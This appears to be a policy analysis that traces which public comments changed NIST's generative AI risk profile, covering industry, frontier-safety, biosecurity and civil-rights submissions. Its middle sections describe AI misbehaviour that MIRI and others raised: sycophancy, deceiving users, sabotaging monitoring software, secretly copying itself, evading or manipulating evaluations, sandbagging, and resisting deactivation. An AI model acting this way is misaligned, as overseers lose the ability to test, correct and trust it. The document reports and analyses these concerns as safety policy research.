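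NIST did not publish a list of reasons for these changes. In one footnote, it reports that "some commenters" object to the word "hallucination" because it treats software as if it were human. But the draft already used "confabulation", so NIST was not acknowledging a change to the draft. The commenters may have been responding to the request for information instead.

### What SIIA asked for

SIIA made seven recommendations, some with several parts. The table covers the requests whose outcomes are reasonably clear.

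| Request | Outcome | Evidence grade |
|---|---|---|
| Clarify which models the profile covers, and don't treat all foundation models as "dual-use" | Adopted | Matching substance only |
| Organise the risks under the framework's characteristics of trustworthy AI | Partly adopted | Matching substance only |
| Assess systems by their technical features and tailor the actions to them | Partly adopted | Matching wording |
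| State which actions are for developers and which for deployers | Not adopted | No trace |
| Stop presenting over 315 actions as a minimum for everyone | Adopted | Matching substance only |
| Help organisations decide which actions come first | Partly adopted | Matching substance only, and weak |
| Reconsider an action on sharing data so that others can reproduce results | Adopted | Matching substance only |
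| Present third-party audits as optional | Adopted | Matching substance only |
| Add guidance for small and medium-sized organisations | Not adopted | No trace |

The evidence of influence is strongest for the request about technical features. SIIA wrote that a system's risks depend on its architecture, "training mechanism, applications, training libraries" and other features. It also discussed how much access outsiders have to a model, including its weights (the numbers it learns in training). In the final text, NIST added that risks vary with "model or system architecture, training mechanisms and libraries", types of data, levels of access or availability of weights, and the application. "Training libraries" is an unusual item in such a list, and the two lists overlap in several other places, so SIIA is a likely source, though another commenter may have sent similar wording.

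SIIA got much less than it wanted, though. It had suggested that the profile begin by sorting systems into types, with different actions for each. NIST wrote only that organisations "may choose to tailor" how they measure risks.

SIIA may have persuaded NIST to link the risks to the framework's trustworthy characteristics, but there is no good evidence that NIST copied SIIA's table. The table, in SIIA's letter, links 11 of the 12 risks to the framework's seven characteristics, and the final text lists similar links after each risk. Of SIIA's 21 links, 17 are also in NIST's version. But NIST made 41 of the 77 possible links for those 11 risks, so about 11 of SIIA's would have matched by chance. Other matches are obvious, such as the link between data privacy and "privacy-enhanced". NIST also kept its separate list of 12 risks, which SIIA had argued was unnecessary, and linked environmental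 impacts to safety and transparency, although SIIA wanted environmental impacts handled separately.

NIST met SIIA's objection by removing the "foundational" label, but this made it harder to decide which actions to prioritise. SIIA had complained that so many actions could not all be essential, and wanted help choosing among them. The label was a poor guide, but it was the only ranking in the draft. Apart from a general remark that organisations may wish to spend more on risks that are more severe and likely, the final text leaves about 200 actions unranked.

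SIIA also failed to get NIST to divide duties between developers and deployers. Below each group of actions, NIST lists the kinds of work involved, such as procurement or monitoring. It warns that some actions are for developers and others for deployers, but doesn't say which. For example, a hospital might use another company's model to write discharge letters. One recommended action is to check whether training data raises copyright or privacy problems. The work listed below it includes procurement and monitoring, which the hospital does, but the hospital probably can't see the data. SIIA had warned that a deployer may have no way to document a developer's sources.

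SIIA argued that nobody had yet standardised audit methods and that auditors might expose trade secrets or sensitive data. NIST now recommends independent "evaluations" and "assessments", and the word "audit" does not appear in any action under govern, map or measure. NIST had made a similar substitution in version 1.0 of the framework.

### When companies disagreed

Hugging Face, which runs a large platform for sharing AI models and data, proposed additions to the profile. Its submission also praised at least a dozen of the draft actions, citing them by number (Hugging Face, 2024).

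At least four of the actions Hugging Face praised are also among the 52 that SIIA wanted NIST to refine. They disagree most clearly over the action on reproducing results, which recommended sharing data "publicly or privately", publishing records of experiments and tracking model versions. SIIA thought this would create security risks and expose valuable intellectual property. Hugging Face supported the action and pointed to public leaderboards, which rank models by their test results. The disagreement makes sense because Hugging Face hosts shared data and leaderboards, while many of SIIA's members sell data or software.

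The action is gone from its place in the final text, and no action under govern, map or measure replaces it. SIIA got the outcome it wanted on a point that companies disagreed about. But about half of the draft's actions were removed, so any one of them had roughly an even chance of being cut whether or not anyone complained.

SIIA had marked the draft action on transparency policies for refinement, while Hugging Face had endorsed it. In the final version, organisations should document where training data came from "while balancing the proprietary nature of training approaches". This matches SIIA's general request to weigh openness against intellectual property, but keeps the policy that Hugging Face supported.

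Hugging Face's own additions did less well. It wanted developers to consult subject experts on high-stakes factual questions, such as fact-checking during elections, as well as on subjective ones. The final action still gives only hateful content as its example. Hugging Face also wanted a separate action telling developers to collect as little personal data as possible, but there is none under govern, map or measure.

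On energy, NIST's final text was closer to Hugging Face's view. Hugging Face argued that discussion of AI's environmental effects concentrated too much on training and neglected the energy that models use afterwards. The final text recommends measuring the effects of training, fine-tuning and deployment. But Hugging Face was criticizing the wider debate, so NIST may have agreed with it all along.

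### Copyright and the states

The American Association of Independent Music, the National Music Publishers' Association and the Recording Industry Association of America sent a joint submission. Their members disagree with AI developers about whether a company may train a model on copyrighted work without permission.

NIST did not take a position on whether the use of copyrighted works is fair use, the legal doctrine that allows some copying without permission. It wrote that risks may arise "where the use of copyrighted works is not a fair use". It added that output which repeats memorised training material could infringe copyright, and that the status of output that only resembles a protected work is still under debate. The status of imitations of a person's voice or likeness, which matters a great deal to musicians, is also under debate.

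The actions are similarly cautious. Organisations should check whether their use of training data is legal and have a process for handling infringement claims. A record label can use this to demand that a developer check its data, and the developer can reply that the law permits what it did. SIIA had pointed out that courts and the US Copyright Office were still working on these questions, and NIST's wording leaves room for whatever they decide. Copyright was already one of the draft's 12 risks, and the music associations' interest in the subject is not enough reason to credit them with the passage.

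The same applies to the attorney general of Tennessee and the 13 states that joined the submission. NIST lists them as commenters, but that doesn't prove it changed anything for them.

### Whether companies caused the cuts

Industry complaints may not explain why NIST cut the list from 400 actions to 200. SIIA warned that the full list would burden smaller organisations, but it mostly asked NIST to rank the actions, match them to different systems and assign them to the right organisations. NIST could have done all of this without deleting any. Hugging Face did not want a shorter list either.

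SIIA objected to the number of actions on content provenance. It supported the technology but thought NIST was recommending it before the methods were ready. In the final text, 29 of the 169 actions under govern, map and measure, or about one in six, still mention provenance. Several of these actions involve measuring how well the methods work, which partly addresses SIIA's concern. But if companies had chosen what to cut, provenance would probably have been a smaller part of what remained.

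NIST gave a different explanation. It wrote that it had left out some of the framework's subcategories because the profile concentrated on the working group's four subjects, and that it might add those subcategories later. Provenance was one of the four subjects. NIST's staff may also have wanted to remove repetition from a draft they had written quickly, and they had less than eight weeks after the deadline to do it. A shorter list would also have suited some commenters outside industry, since a group concerned with one risk may worry that readers will overlook the action it favours among 400 others.

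BSA, TechNet, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI, IBM and Amazon also commented on the draft. If most of them asked for fewer actions and nobody else did, the case for industry influence on the cuts would be much stronger, but SIIA's letter doesn't show what they asked for. The letter is better evidence of influence on the "foundational" label, because SIIA objected to a particular sentence and explained why, and NIST removed it.

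## What frontier-safety groups asked of the generative AI profile

Some of the strongest evidence that a comment changed the profile comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California frontier-safety group that works on the dangers of smarter-than-human AI. Two sentences from its comment appear almost word for word in the final text. MIRI's main request was a new risk category for misalignment, which means that an AI system's goals or behaviour differ from what people intend. NIST did not add the category, and it also removed the draft's few words on misalignment from the list of risks.

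### Who asked for what

NIST's list of commenters includes ten organisations concerned with severe risks: the nine frontier-safety groups and UC Berkeley. The outcomes below cover only two of them, MIRI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, and are not evidence of how the other eight fared. They also cover the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which studies pandemics and biological weapons and is not a frontier-safety group.

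Some of those eight had told NIST about their concerns before the draft. In its reply to the December 2023 request for information, Apollo Research linked the benefits of AI to limiting the risks of accidents, misuse and loss of control. The Future of Life Institute's *Response to Request for Information* (2024) asked NIST to consider minimum criteria for unacceptable risks, among other subjects. After the draft appeared, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, published *What's Missing from NIST's New Guidance on Generative AI*, which praised NIST's separate plan for AI standards but said the profile's section on the 12 risks had "missed the mark".

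In MIRI's *Comments on NIST AI 600-1, AI RMF* (2024), the institute's main requests, apart from the misalignment category, were:

- an "affirmative case", in which the developer of a dangerous system has to show that continuing is safe
- tests for abilities that nobody trained the system to have, including the ability to evade or manipulate the tests themselves
- audits by qualified outsiders, with public results where that is safe
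- protection against theft of a model, including theft by foreign governments
- five glossary terms, such as "emergent capabilities"

Six researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI wrote its submission, *Comments on NIST's Draft Profile on Generative AI* (Murray, Schuett and colleagues, 2024), and noted that the views were their own. They proposed adding six risks to the profile: job losses from automation, persuasion and deception, accidents, collective failure, loss of control, and election interference. They also wanted AI developers to adopt practices common in other industries, including a board risk committee that meets at least quarterly and a senior risk executive with no responsibility for products.

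### Weapons information and weapons capabilities

In the draft, NIST called its first risk "CBRN Information", after chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to NIST AI 6001 RFC* (2024) argued that this was both too broad and too narrow. It was too broad because it would cover general facts about the anthrax bacterium, which occurs in nature. The phrase "dangerous biological materials" could also include a laboratory chemical that gives one person a severe allergic reaction.

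The Center argued that a heading about information was too narrow, because a weapon-maker needs more than information. An automated laboratory could build a virus from scratch without informing anyone, and an AI tutor that coaches a beginner through laboratory work provides more than facts. The Center proposed the heading "CBRN Capabilities", limited to harms on the scale of a whole society. It also wanted NIST to treat chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons separately, because the precautions differ.

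| Subject | Draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| What AI makes easier | Access to "materially nefarious information" | Access to or synthesis of such information "or design capabilities" |
| Other dangers included | "dangerous biological materials" | "dangerous materials or agents" |
| What specialised design tools might do | Help to create "novel biohazards or chemical weapons" | Help with "ideation and design" of new harmful agents |
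| Monitoring of AI's ability to help plan attacks | "should be carefully monitored" | Assessments "would be enhanced by monitoring" |

The Center asked for the word "capabilities", which appears in the final heading, "CBRN Information or Capabilities". But the word is common in AI policy, so NIST may not have taken it from the Center's comment. NIST also kept "Information" and kept the four kinds of weapon together. It deleted "biological" from the phrase about dangerous materials, which made the definition broader when the Center wanted it narrower.

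The Center had more success with the suggested actions. It had complained that four of the draft's actions on weapons all concerned training data, although a developer can also take precautions when it trains, releases and monitors a model. One of the four recommended policies to keep weapons information out of the data. NIST removed that action from the govern function, where it now recommends evaluating a system's "risk-relevant capabilities" and the strength of its safety measures before and after deployment. NIST weakened another of the four. It now tells organisations to consider the disclosure of "inappropriate" weapons information when they set data policies, but no longer tells them to remove that information.

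NIST also recommends involving national security professionals when a system may raise national security risks. None of the three submissions asked for this, so NIST probably also drew on other advice.

### The evidence that NIST relied on

In 2024, critics said NIST treated weapons risks too lightly. Its draft profile cited a study by RAND, a research organisation, which found that language models gave would-be attackers no more help than a web search. Critics objected that this result applied only to models people use through a company's service, where the company can refuse dangerous requests and cut off users. It can do neither once it has published a model's weights, because anyone can then run a copy and retrain it.

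In the final text, NIST links to studies by RAND and OpenAI and reports that models provided "minimal assistance beyond traditional search engine queries". It concludes that the models of the time did not substantially increase the likelihood of an attack.

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security read the same kind of evidence differently. In OpenAI's study, experts with access to GPT-4 were more accurate on all five measures of planning a biological attack. The differences were not statistically significant, but such a small study can't rule out a modest difference. The Center also listed what nobody had tested or published: how much a model trained on virology papers would help an attacker, what a language model could do together with a biological design tool, and how much such design tools alone would help.

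It also did not accept that practical skill would remain a reliable barrier. Researchers can already rent time on laboratory machines and control them remotely, and language models have directed research robots through laboratory tasks.

NIST addresses little of this in its final text. It notes that the studies apply to models "at the time", and that the danger depends on whether information is what attackers lack. But it states that producing such weapons "will continue to require" expertise, materials and infrastructure, which is close to the assumption the Center questioned. It writes elsewhere in the profile that risks vary with the availability of a model's weights, but does not mention this in the passage on weapons.

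NIST softened its account of the danger by changing its wording on monitoring from "should be" to "would be enhanced by", but it strengthened some of its advice on testing for the danger. It had done the reverse with fairness in the AI RMF.

### Misalignment and deception

MIRI gave sycophancy as a mild example of misalignment that people had already observed in leading language models. A sycophantic model tells users what it expects them to want to hear, even if it isn't true. MIRI worried more about later systems, which might sabotage the security software that monitors them, deceive their users, or secretly copy themselves to another computer.

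The draft had mentioned "misalignment or mis-specification of goals" under a risk category called Human-AI Configuration, which is mainly about how people relate to AI systems. MIRI argued that misalignment can arise when no person is involved and needs its own tests and precautions. It proposed splitting the category in two. Murray and colleagues similarly objected that the category covered both people's reluctance to use automated systems and models' ability to deceive, which cause different harms and need different remedies.

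NIST's final definition of Human-AI Configuration lists exactly the items MIRI wanted to leave there: inappropriate anthropomorphism (treating software as human), aversion to algorithms, automation bias, over-reliance and emotional entanglement. But NIST did not create the second category, to which MIRI wanted to move misalignment and deceptive behaviour, so neither appears in any of the 12 definitions.

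MIRI ended up further from its goal than if NIST had changed nothing. A researcher who scored only the old category would still record a success for MIRI, because the text moved towards its proposal. The two complaints may have contributed to the deletion by persuading NIST that misalignment was in the wrong place, but there is no direct evidence of this.

NIST does discuss deception elsewhere in the final text, under confabulation, its word for false statements that a model presents confidently. It warns that a language model might claim to be human, and calls the extent to which models can deceive people an emerging area of study. NIST thus treats deception mostly as a by-product of inaccurate output. A system that misleads its operators to achieve something would need different precautions, since improving its accuracy might not make it more honest.

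The other risks that Murray and colleagues proposed had mixed results:

- Loss of control and accidents did not become categories.
- Collective failure, in which many systems go wrong together because they depend on the same model, appears as part of bias and homogenisation. NIST gives hiring and lending as settings where this could happen, and Murray and colleagues had also used hiring as their example.
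- NIST mentions effects on labour markets but does not list them as a separate risk.
- Election interference has no category either, although disinformation does, and the draft already mentioned effects on democratic processes.

Murray and colleagues also suggested three ways to group the risks, one of which separated malicious users, other users, and the wider AI industry. A NIST footnote gives a similar division into technical faults, misuse by people, and effects on society. NIST credits this grouping partly to the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, which makes the footnote look less like a partial success for Murray and colleagues. The report's interim version came out in May, so the footnote could not have appeared in the same form in NIST's April draft. The Johns Hopkins submission cited the same report and may have helped bring it to NIST's attention.

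### The two sentences from MIRI

MIRI asked NIST to extend one of the draft's recommended actions by adding that organisations should have "warning systems" to detect when people use a system in a new domain, where earlier assumptions about its safety may no longer hold. For example, a hospital that approved a model for writing discharge letters would want to know if doctors started asking the model to choose treatments.

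NIST added the sentence, which almost certainly came from MIRI. It kept 22 words in a row, apart from shortening "Generative AI" to "GAI". MIRI had written that the assumptions related to "risk, security, and safety". NIST changed this to "mapped risks such as security, and safety", leaving a comma that makes sense only in MIRI's list of three.

In the other sentence, MIRI recommended that "protocols are put in place" to ensure that organisations can deactivate AI systems when necessary. NIST removed only the word "that" and placed the sentence under the govern function instead of manage. The grammar also suggests that the sentence was borrowed, since most of NIST's actions begin with an instruction such as "establish" or "document", and this one doesn't.

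Both times, NIST left out the part that showed why MIRI was worried. MIRI's example of a new domain was a system that had gained access to new information or capabilities, a change that nobody would notice by watching only how people use the system. MIRI also wanted deactivation to be possible "even in the face of strong incentives to the contrary", because a company may be reluctant to switch off a profitable system. NIST had edited the Future of Life Institute's sentences in much the same way in 2021. The remaining text in the profile is sensible advice for almost any software, and a company could follow it without thinking about misalignment.

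### Tests of dangerous capabilities

In a dangerous-capability test, evaluators try to get a model to do something harmful, such as help plan an attack, under controlled conditions. A reassuring result may mean only that the evaluators didn't try hard enough. MIRI therefore asked NIST to define "capability elicitation", the methods for getting a model to perform as well as it can, such as giving it tools or additional training. NIST put no glossary in the profile but promised one on its website.

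Murray and colleagues wrote that the draft's actions covered evaluations "fairly extensively". Two of the actions they cited, on testing claims about a model's abilities and on not generalising from anecdotes, are in the final text. They still wanted tests of every capability that could lead to harm.

The final text has a more specific action on such tests. NIST recommends that organisations establish a test plan and a response policy "before developing highly capable models", and then check periodically for dangerous CBRN weapons and cyberattack abilities. In the draft, the action with the same number was about internal audits, so NIST either wrote this one after the comment period or moved it from elsewhere. It fits what Murray and colleagues wanted and MIRI's request that developers forecast the risks of future systems before building them, but it shares no distinctive wording with either.

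NIST's wording is also odd, because it says the tests should find out whether "the model may misuse" weapons information, as if the model were the attacker. NIST probably meant that people may misuse the model, since it did not adopt MIRI's proposals for testing a system that works against its developers. MIRI had suggested that testers check whether a system can evade or manipulate evaluations, and that they run some exercises assuming it is trying to defeat the safety measures. Neither idea appears in the actions MIRI wanted to change or in the category it chose for the new ones. The omission could undermine the rest of the advice, because a test is of little use if the model can recognise it and hide what it can do.

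MIRI also worried about risks that nobody can measure. It wanted organisations to decide whether it was safe to continue despite such risks, and not to assume that a risk is small because it is hard to measure. NIST asks organisations to document these risks and explain why they can't measure them, but doesn't ask them to decide whether to continue.

NIST did accept one small correction from Murray and colleagues, who noticed that it had linked an exercise for finding unforeseen failures to "Unknowns", which was not one of the profile's 12 risks. The final text links the exercise to information security, but it still links another action to "Civil Rights violations", which is not one of the 12 either.

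### Thresholds for halting development or release

Murray and colleagues wanted developers to specify in advance what level of capability would make them pause, and which levels of risk they would accept, refuse, or accept only with certain precautions. The closest thing they found in the draft was an action on "go/no-go" deployment decisions, and they asked NIST to make that action more prominent.

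| Subject | Draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Approving deployment | "minimum thresholds for performance" | "minimum thresholds for performance or assurance criteria" |
| Reconsidering how much risk to tolerate | Because of "broad GAI risks" | Also because of "unacceptable negative risk", including where "large-scale risks could occur" |
| Stopping | No similar action cited by Murray and colleagues | "Devise a plan to halt development or deployment" if the risk is unacceptable |

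NIST moved the action on go/no-go decisions to an earlier category, which covers how much risk management an organisation needs. The action is a little more prominent there, especially in a shorter list. Murray and colleagues gained more from the plan to halt development. They had looked for advice on pausing and cited only the deployment thresholds, so the plan was probably new.

However, NIST could have taken the idea from its own AI RMF. Version 1.0 already advised organisations to stop development when a system presents "unacceptable negative risk levels", and the profile repeats two of that passage's three examples almost exactly. NIST changed the third from "catastrophic risks are present" to "large-scale risks could occur". "Large-scale" sounds less alarming, but the new condition covers more cases because the risks only have to be possible. The profile's advice is weaker, because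 it tells developers to plan for stopping and to reconsider how much risk they tolerate, whereas the framework tells them to stop.

The request is hard to credit to any one group. Murray and colleagues asked for commitments to pause, the Future of Life Institute had asked in February for criteria for unacceptable risk, and the Berkeley researchers had probably influenced the framework's passage in 2022.

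MIRI's affirmative case would have gone further than a threshold, which lets a developer continue unless a test finds a problem. It would have reversed the burden of proof, requiring the developer of a dangerous system to stop unless it could show that the system would not cause harm. NIST included nothing like this in the category where MIRI had put it.

Murray and colleagues also wanted each developer to have a single safety policy for catastrophic risks, including commitments to test models, pause if safeguards are inadequate, and verify that the company follows the policy. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had such policies, and 13 more companies had recently promised to write them. This was a strong argument for the request because Congress had told NIST to incorporate industry best practices. NIST included some parts of such a policy, such as the test plan and the plan to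 halt, but did not recommend that developers combine them in one policy.

### Outside evaluation and whistleblowers

NIST changed only one word on audits between the draft and the final text, replacing "independent external audits" with "independent external evaluations" in an example of how to get feedback on a system. This suited SIIA, which wanted audits to be optional, but MIRI and Murray and colleagues had asked for more outside auditing.

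An evaluation usually tests a model, while an audit can also examine the company. If a developer has a good policy on halting development but ignores it under commercial pressure, someone who tests only the model may never find out. Murray and colleagues asked for outside checks on risk management for this kind of reason, but the evaluations NIST recommends are mainly of models and systems.

They also repeated their organisation's 2022 request for internal audit. NIST again left internal audit out of the actions under the Govern function, along with the board committee and the risk executive.

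Their request on whistleblowers was more successful. In the draft, NIST only told organisations to include generative AI in their existing whistleblower policies. It now recommends "mechanisms to provide protections" for people who report that their organisation is breaking the law or endangering the public. UC Berkeley and Color of Change had both asked for whistleblower protection in 2021, and NIST left it out of that year's concept paper.

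If no law has been broken and no harm has occurred, the protection applies only when the danger is "specific and empirically well-substantiated". An AI company employee with test results showing that a model helps people make weapons could probably meet this standard. Someone who suspects that a model is deceiving its testers would find it harder. The phrase is not in the submission by Murray and colleagues, but it is unusual enough to be worth looking for in the other submissions.

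### Why NIST left misalignment out

NIST may have left out loss of control because of the profile's scope. It wrote that the profile concentrates on risks with "an existing empirical evidence base" and does not consider speculative risks from more advanced future systems. Murray and colleagues had asked NIST to add loss of control and to define the scope of its list, including the period it covered, so this statement may be a response to their request about scope.

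MIRI had partly conceded the point, writing that current systems lacked many of the capabilities that would make misalignment seriously dangerous and that the risks "may seem speculative". But NIST did not apply its rule evenly. It began its passage on weapons with "In the future" and acknowledged that some of the abilities it described were beyond existing tools. By contrast, researchers had already found sycophancy in leading models, and Murray and colleagues cited seven works on persuasion and deception, one of them by Apollo Research. The rule can explain why NIST left out the risk of a system escaping human control, but not why it left out misalignment altogether.

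Lack of time is a less convincing explanation. NIST had under eight weeks after the deadline, but MIRI had supplied a definition, a list of contents and suggested actions, and NIST revised its advice on halting development and protecting whistleblowers in that time. The short timetable may explain why NIST deleted the words instead of moving them, since deletion was the quickest way to tidy a category that two submissions had criticised.

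NIST might also have intended to cover these risks in other guidance. On the day it published the final profile, it released the first draft of the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024). This could be why the profile has so little detail on weapons, but it can't explain the treatment of misalignment, because misuse is something that people do with a model. In its *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), sent that September, MIRI noted that accidents and misalignment still needed their own guidance.

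The structure of the AI RMF was not an obstacle either. Berkeley's *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) uses the framework's own categories, and places manipulation, deception and loss of control under the framework's Map function. It also covers sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs badly on a test of dangerous abilities. Berkeley published the first version in 2023, so NIST had an example to work from, although that version included less about deception.

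The remaining explanation is that NIST decided on the merits, and its earlier decisions support this. It removed the alignment of advanced AI from the framework after the concept paper, and in 2022 it did not adopt the Centre for the Governance of AI's request for a principle of alignment. On those occasions it had more time and no misuse guidance to refer to. NIST's staff, or the people who approved their work, most likely thought misalignment was not well enough established to include and held it to a stricter standard than they applied to weapons, though this is an inference.

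### Requests and outcomes

Where a request names a place in the profile, the outcome refers to that place.

| Request | Who asked | Outcome | Evidence grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rename "CBRN Information" as "CBRN Capabilities" | Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security | Partly adopted | Matching wording, but only one common word |
| Treat the four kinds of weapon separately | Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security | Not adopted | No trace |
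| Address weapons risks at stages other than the choice of training data | Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security | Partly adopted | Matching substance only |
| Make misalignment a separate risk | MIRI | Not adopted, and the draft's mention removed from the risk list | No trace |
| Add loss of control, and persuasion and deception, as risks | Murray and colleagues | Not adopted | No trace |
| Define the scope of the risk list | Murray and colleagues | Partly adopted | Matching substance only |
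| Set up warning systems for use in new domains | MIRI | Adopted, without MIRI's example | Matching wording |
| Ensure that organisations can deactivate systems despite incentives not to | MIRI | Partly adopted | Matching wording |
| Evaluate harmful capabilities | MIRI; Murray and colleagues | Partly adopted | Matching substance only |
| Test whether a system can evade or manipulate evaluations | MIRI | Not adopted | No trace |
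| Require an affirmative case before continuing with a dangerous system | MIRI | Not adopted | No trace |
| Make go/no-go thresholds more prominent | Murray and colleagues | Partly adopted | Matching substance only, and weak |
| Commit to pausing when safeguards are inadequate | Murray and colleagues | Partly adopted | Matching substance only |
| Get outside assurance of a company's risk management | Murray and colleagues | Partly adopted, mainly for models and systems | Matching substance only, and weak |
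| Create an internal audit function, a board risk committee and a chief risk officer | Murray and colleagues | Not adopted | No trace |
| Protect whistleblowers | Murray and colleagues | Adopted, with conditions | Matching substance only |

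## What civil-rights and consumer groups asked of the generative AI profile

NIST's draft already included bias, privacy and abusive imagery among its 12 risks, so civil-rights groups had less need than frontier-safety groups to argue that their subjects belonged in the profile. However, they had more to lose when NIST halved the number of suggested actions.

### Who asked for what

Five of the 82 submissions came from civil-rights and consumer groups. A sixth came from the Data & Society Research Institute, which works on similar questions. It was the first organisation on NIST's list to comment, on 23 May. The main concerns of five of these six were:

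- Public Knowledge, a consumer group that works on copyright and internet policy, warned against excessive caution about intellectual property. Garcia (2024), in *Comments of Public Knowledge*, also asked NIST to address the privacy risks of tracking where content comes from.
- The Electronic Privacy Information Center, or EPIC (2024), wanted NIST to treat the risks of generative AI as extensions of general AI risks, and to add a risk of "data degradation".
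- Data & Society had set out its position in February, in Data & Society's *Response to Request for Information (RFI) Related to NIST's Assignments* (2024). It wanted NIST to define harms broadly, keep the framework's attention to social context, and include historically affected communities in setting standards.
- The National Fair Housing Alliance, which commented jointly with the National Community Reinvestment Coalition, campaigns against discrimination in housing and lending.
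- Queer in AI represents LGBTQ people who work in or are affected by AI. One of its members, Arjun Subramonian, discussed filters that mistake LGBTQ content for harmful content in a June 2024 podcast, Turner Lee, Subramonian and Korpan (2024), in *Creating queer inclusive research and experiences in AI*.

The outcomes below cover Public Knowledge's submission, EPIC's summary of its own submission, and some requests from February 2024. They are not evidence of how the June submissions from the fair-housing groups or Queer in AI fared.

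### New names for two risks

When NIST renamed "Toxicity, Bias, and Homogenization" to "Harmful Bias or Homogenization", it also moved hateful and stereotyping content to what became "Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content". It kept discrimination and unequal performance in the renamed category.

The new label makes some sense, because a chatbot that produces racist insults does a different kind of harm from one that gives worse answers in Spanish. But as a side effect, NIST's final text links hateful content to safety and security and not to fairness.

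NIST's advice matches the new labels only loosely. NIST still recommends benchmarks for hateful content among its actions on fairness, and tags that action only with the bias risk. A company that wants to test its chatbot for slurs will find the advice under fairness.

It is also unclear who wanted the new names. EPIC suggested refining the categories, but the only specific change in its summary is to add data degradation, the damage that AI-written content does to the data used to train later models. NIST discusses this problem, which it calls model collapse, under homogenisation rather than as a separate risk, and recommends checking how much training data is synthetic. Garcia had mentioned model collapse in his comments on the draft, so the subject was probably not new.

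### Discrimination in lending and other services

In one of the final text's most detailed actions, NIST recommends assessing fairness by measuring a system's performance across demographic groups, including how it allocates services and resources. For business processes that produce a decision or a number, it suggests measures such as demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalised odds.

These measures can disagree. Suppose a lender uses generative AI to help decide on loans, and 100 people from each of two groups apply.

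| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would repay | 80 | 50 |
| Of these, approved | 72 (90%) | 45 (90%) |
| Applicants who would not repay | 20 | 50 |
| Of these, approved | 2 (10%) | 5 (10%) |
| All approvals | 74% | 50% |

The lender satisfies equal opportunity, because people who would repay have the same chance of approval in both groups. It also satisfies equalised odds, which additionally requires equal approval rates among people who would not repay. But it fails demographic parity, because the overall approval rates differ. NIST tells organisations to use such measures "where appropriate" without explaining how to choose, so the lender could report only the two it passes. Past discrimination may also have affected who could repay.

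The National Fair Housing Alliance (2025) later told the White House that AI guidelines should include fairness metrics and comply with the laws on fair treatment in housing and financial services. NIST's 2024 profile already included fairness metrics. Its first suggested action is to follow applicable laws, "including those related to data privacy, copyright and intellectual property law". NIST tagged this action as relevant to harmful bias but did not name any anti-discrimination law in it.

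In a footnote, NIST notes that people may disagree about when a difference between groups counts as a harm, because the answer depends on the baseline. It therefore chose examples in which AI makes someone worse off than having no AI system. By that test, a mortgage chatbot that gives white applicants excellent help and Black applicants mediocre help might harm nobody, since all of them got some help. Fair-lending law, however, concerns whether the lender treated the two groups differently. NIST uses the stricter test only to select its examples, but a company could cite it to defend a system that discriminates.

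### Whether NIST weakened its advice on bias

Serena Oduro, a policy analyst at Data & Society, thought NIST had weakened its advice. In *Without Accounting for Bias and Discrimination, AI Safety Standards Will Fall Short* (Oduro, 2024), she wrote that the final actions on harmful bias were less specific than the draft's, citing those on multidisciplinary expertise, participation and ways of evaluating discrimination. She accepted that the draft needed streamlining but saw "no excuse" for holding back on these actions.

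For example, the draft, as Garcia quoted it, recommended analysing transparency reports by demographic group, language group "and other segments relevant to the deployment context". NIST deleted the last phrase. If a landlord uses a chatbot to screen tenants, a relevant segment might be people who pay with housing vouchers, who are neither a demographic group nor a language group. Garcia also cited a seventh action on fairness and bias, but the final text has five.

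NIST still tagged 57 of the final text's 212 actions with harmful bias, compared with 31 for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Oduro praised the advice to continuously monitor a system's effects on different populations. Her complaint is mainly about the level of detail, which a count of actions doesn't measure.

### What affected communities can do

NIST recommends asking affected communities for feedback, involving them in tests, and using their views to identify unacceptable uses of a system. In an appendix, it describes focus groups, surveys and larger trials, and recommends informed consent and compensation for participants. These recommendations match the substance of what Data & Society wanted, but much of this might have been included anyway, because the profile's working group had chosen testing before release as one of its four subjects.

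Suppose the landlord in the example above asks a tenants' association to test the screening chatbot. Under NIST's advice, he would pay the testers and record their findings, but he would not have to accept their conclusions.

The profile offers less help to applicants who want to appeal a rejection by the chatbot. One of the framework's subcategories concerns ways for affected people to "report problems and appeal system outcomes". The profile lists five actions under it, about impact assessments, studies of users, stereotypes, training materials and feedback, but none about appeals. NIST briefly mentions "recourse" in two other places without explaining what it should involve.

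### Copyright and training data

Public Knowledge's submission is the easiest to trace because Garcia quoted four of the draft's actions and proposed a change to each.

| Subject | Draft | Garcia's request | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rights to training data | Use sources that are "licensed or open source" | "conduct an independent legal review" | "Conduct appropriate diligence", including on whether the use is legal |
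| Protected items in the data | "Track the number" of them | Cut this, or only assess the data sources | No such action |
| Statistics on infringement | "Compile and communicate statistics" | Insert "alleged" before "intellectual property infringement" | "Compile statistics on actual policy violations", takedown requests and infringement |
| Output that copies other work | Scan for "plagiarized" material | Write "copyright infringing" instead | Take "reasonable measures", with "plagiarized" kept |

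Garcia wanted the word "alleged" because copyright owners sometimes make false claims. One of his sources reported that YouTube's automated system had flagged a video of a cat purring. NIST added "actual", which seems to mean the opposite but may serve the same purpose, since a false claim is not an actual infringement. NIST also dropped "and communicate", which Garcia had not requested. Elsewhere in the profile, NIST still recommends sharing transparency reports.

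Garcia's clearest success concerned journalism. He objected to the draft's wording after the phrase "legal fora" because readers might think news publishers had a right to payment when developers used their work. In the final text, the sentence after that phrase covers people's likenesses and voices, and the passage does not mention journalism. Garcia had identified the exact place, so he plausibly influenced the change, but AI developers had an obvious interest in the same deletion.

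In support of these edits, Garcia wrote that companies already have strong reasons to avoid copyright infringement, because the law is well developed and the damages are predictable. They have weaker reasons to prevent biased output, which mostly harms other people. If NIST encouraged even more caution about copyright, companies might restrict their training data so much that their models represented fewer kinds of people.

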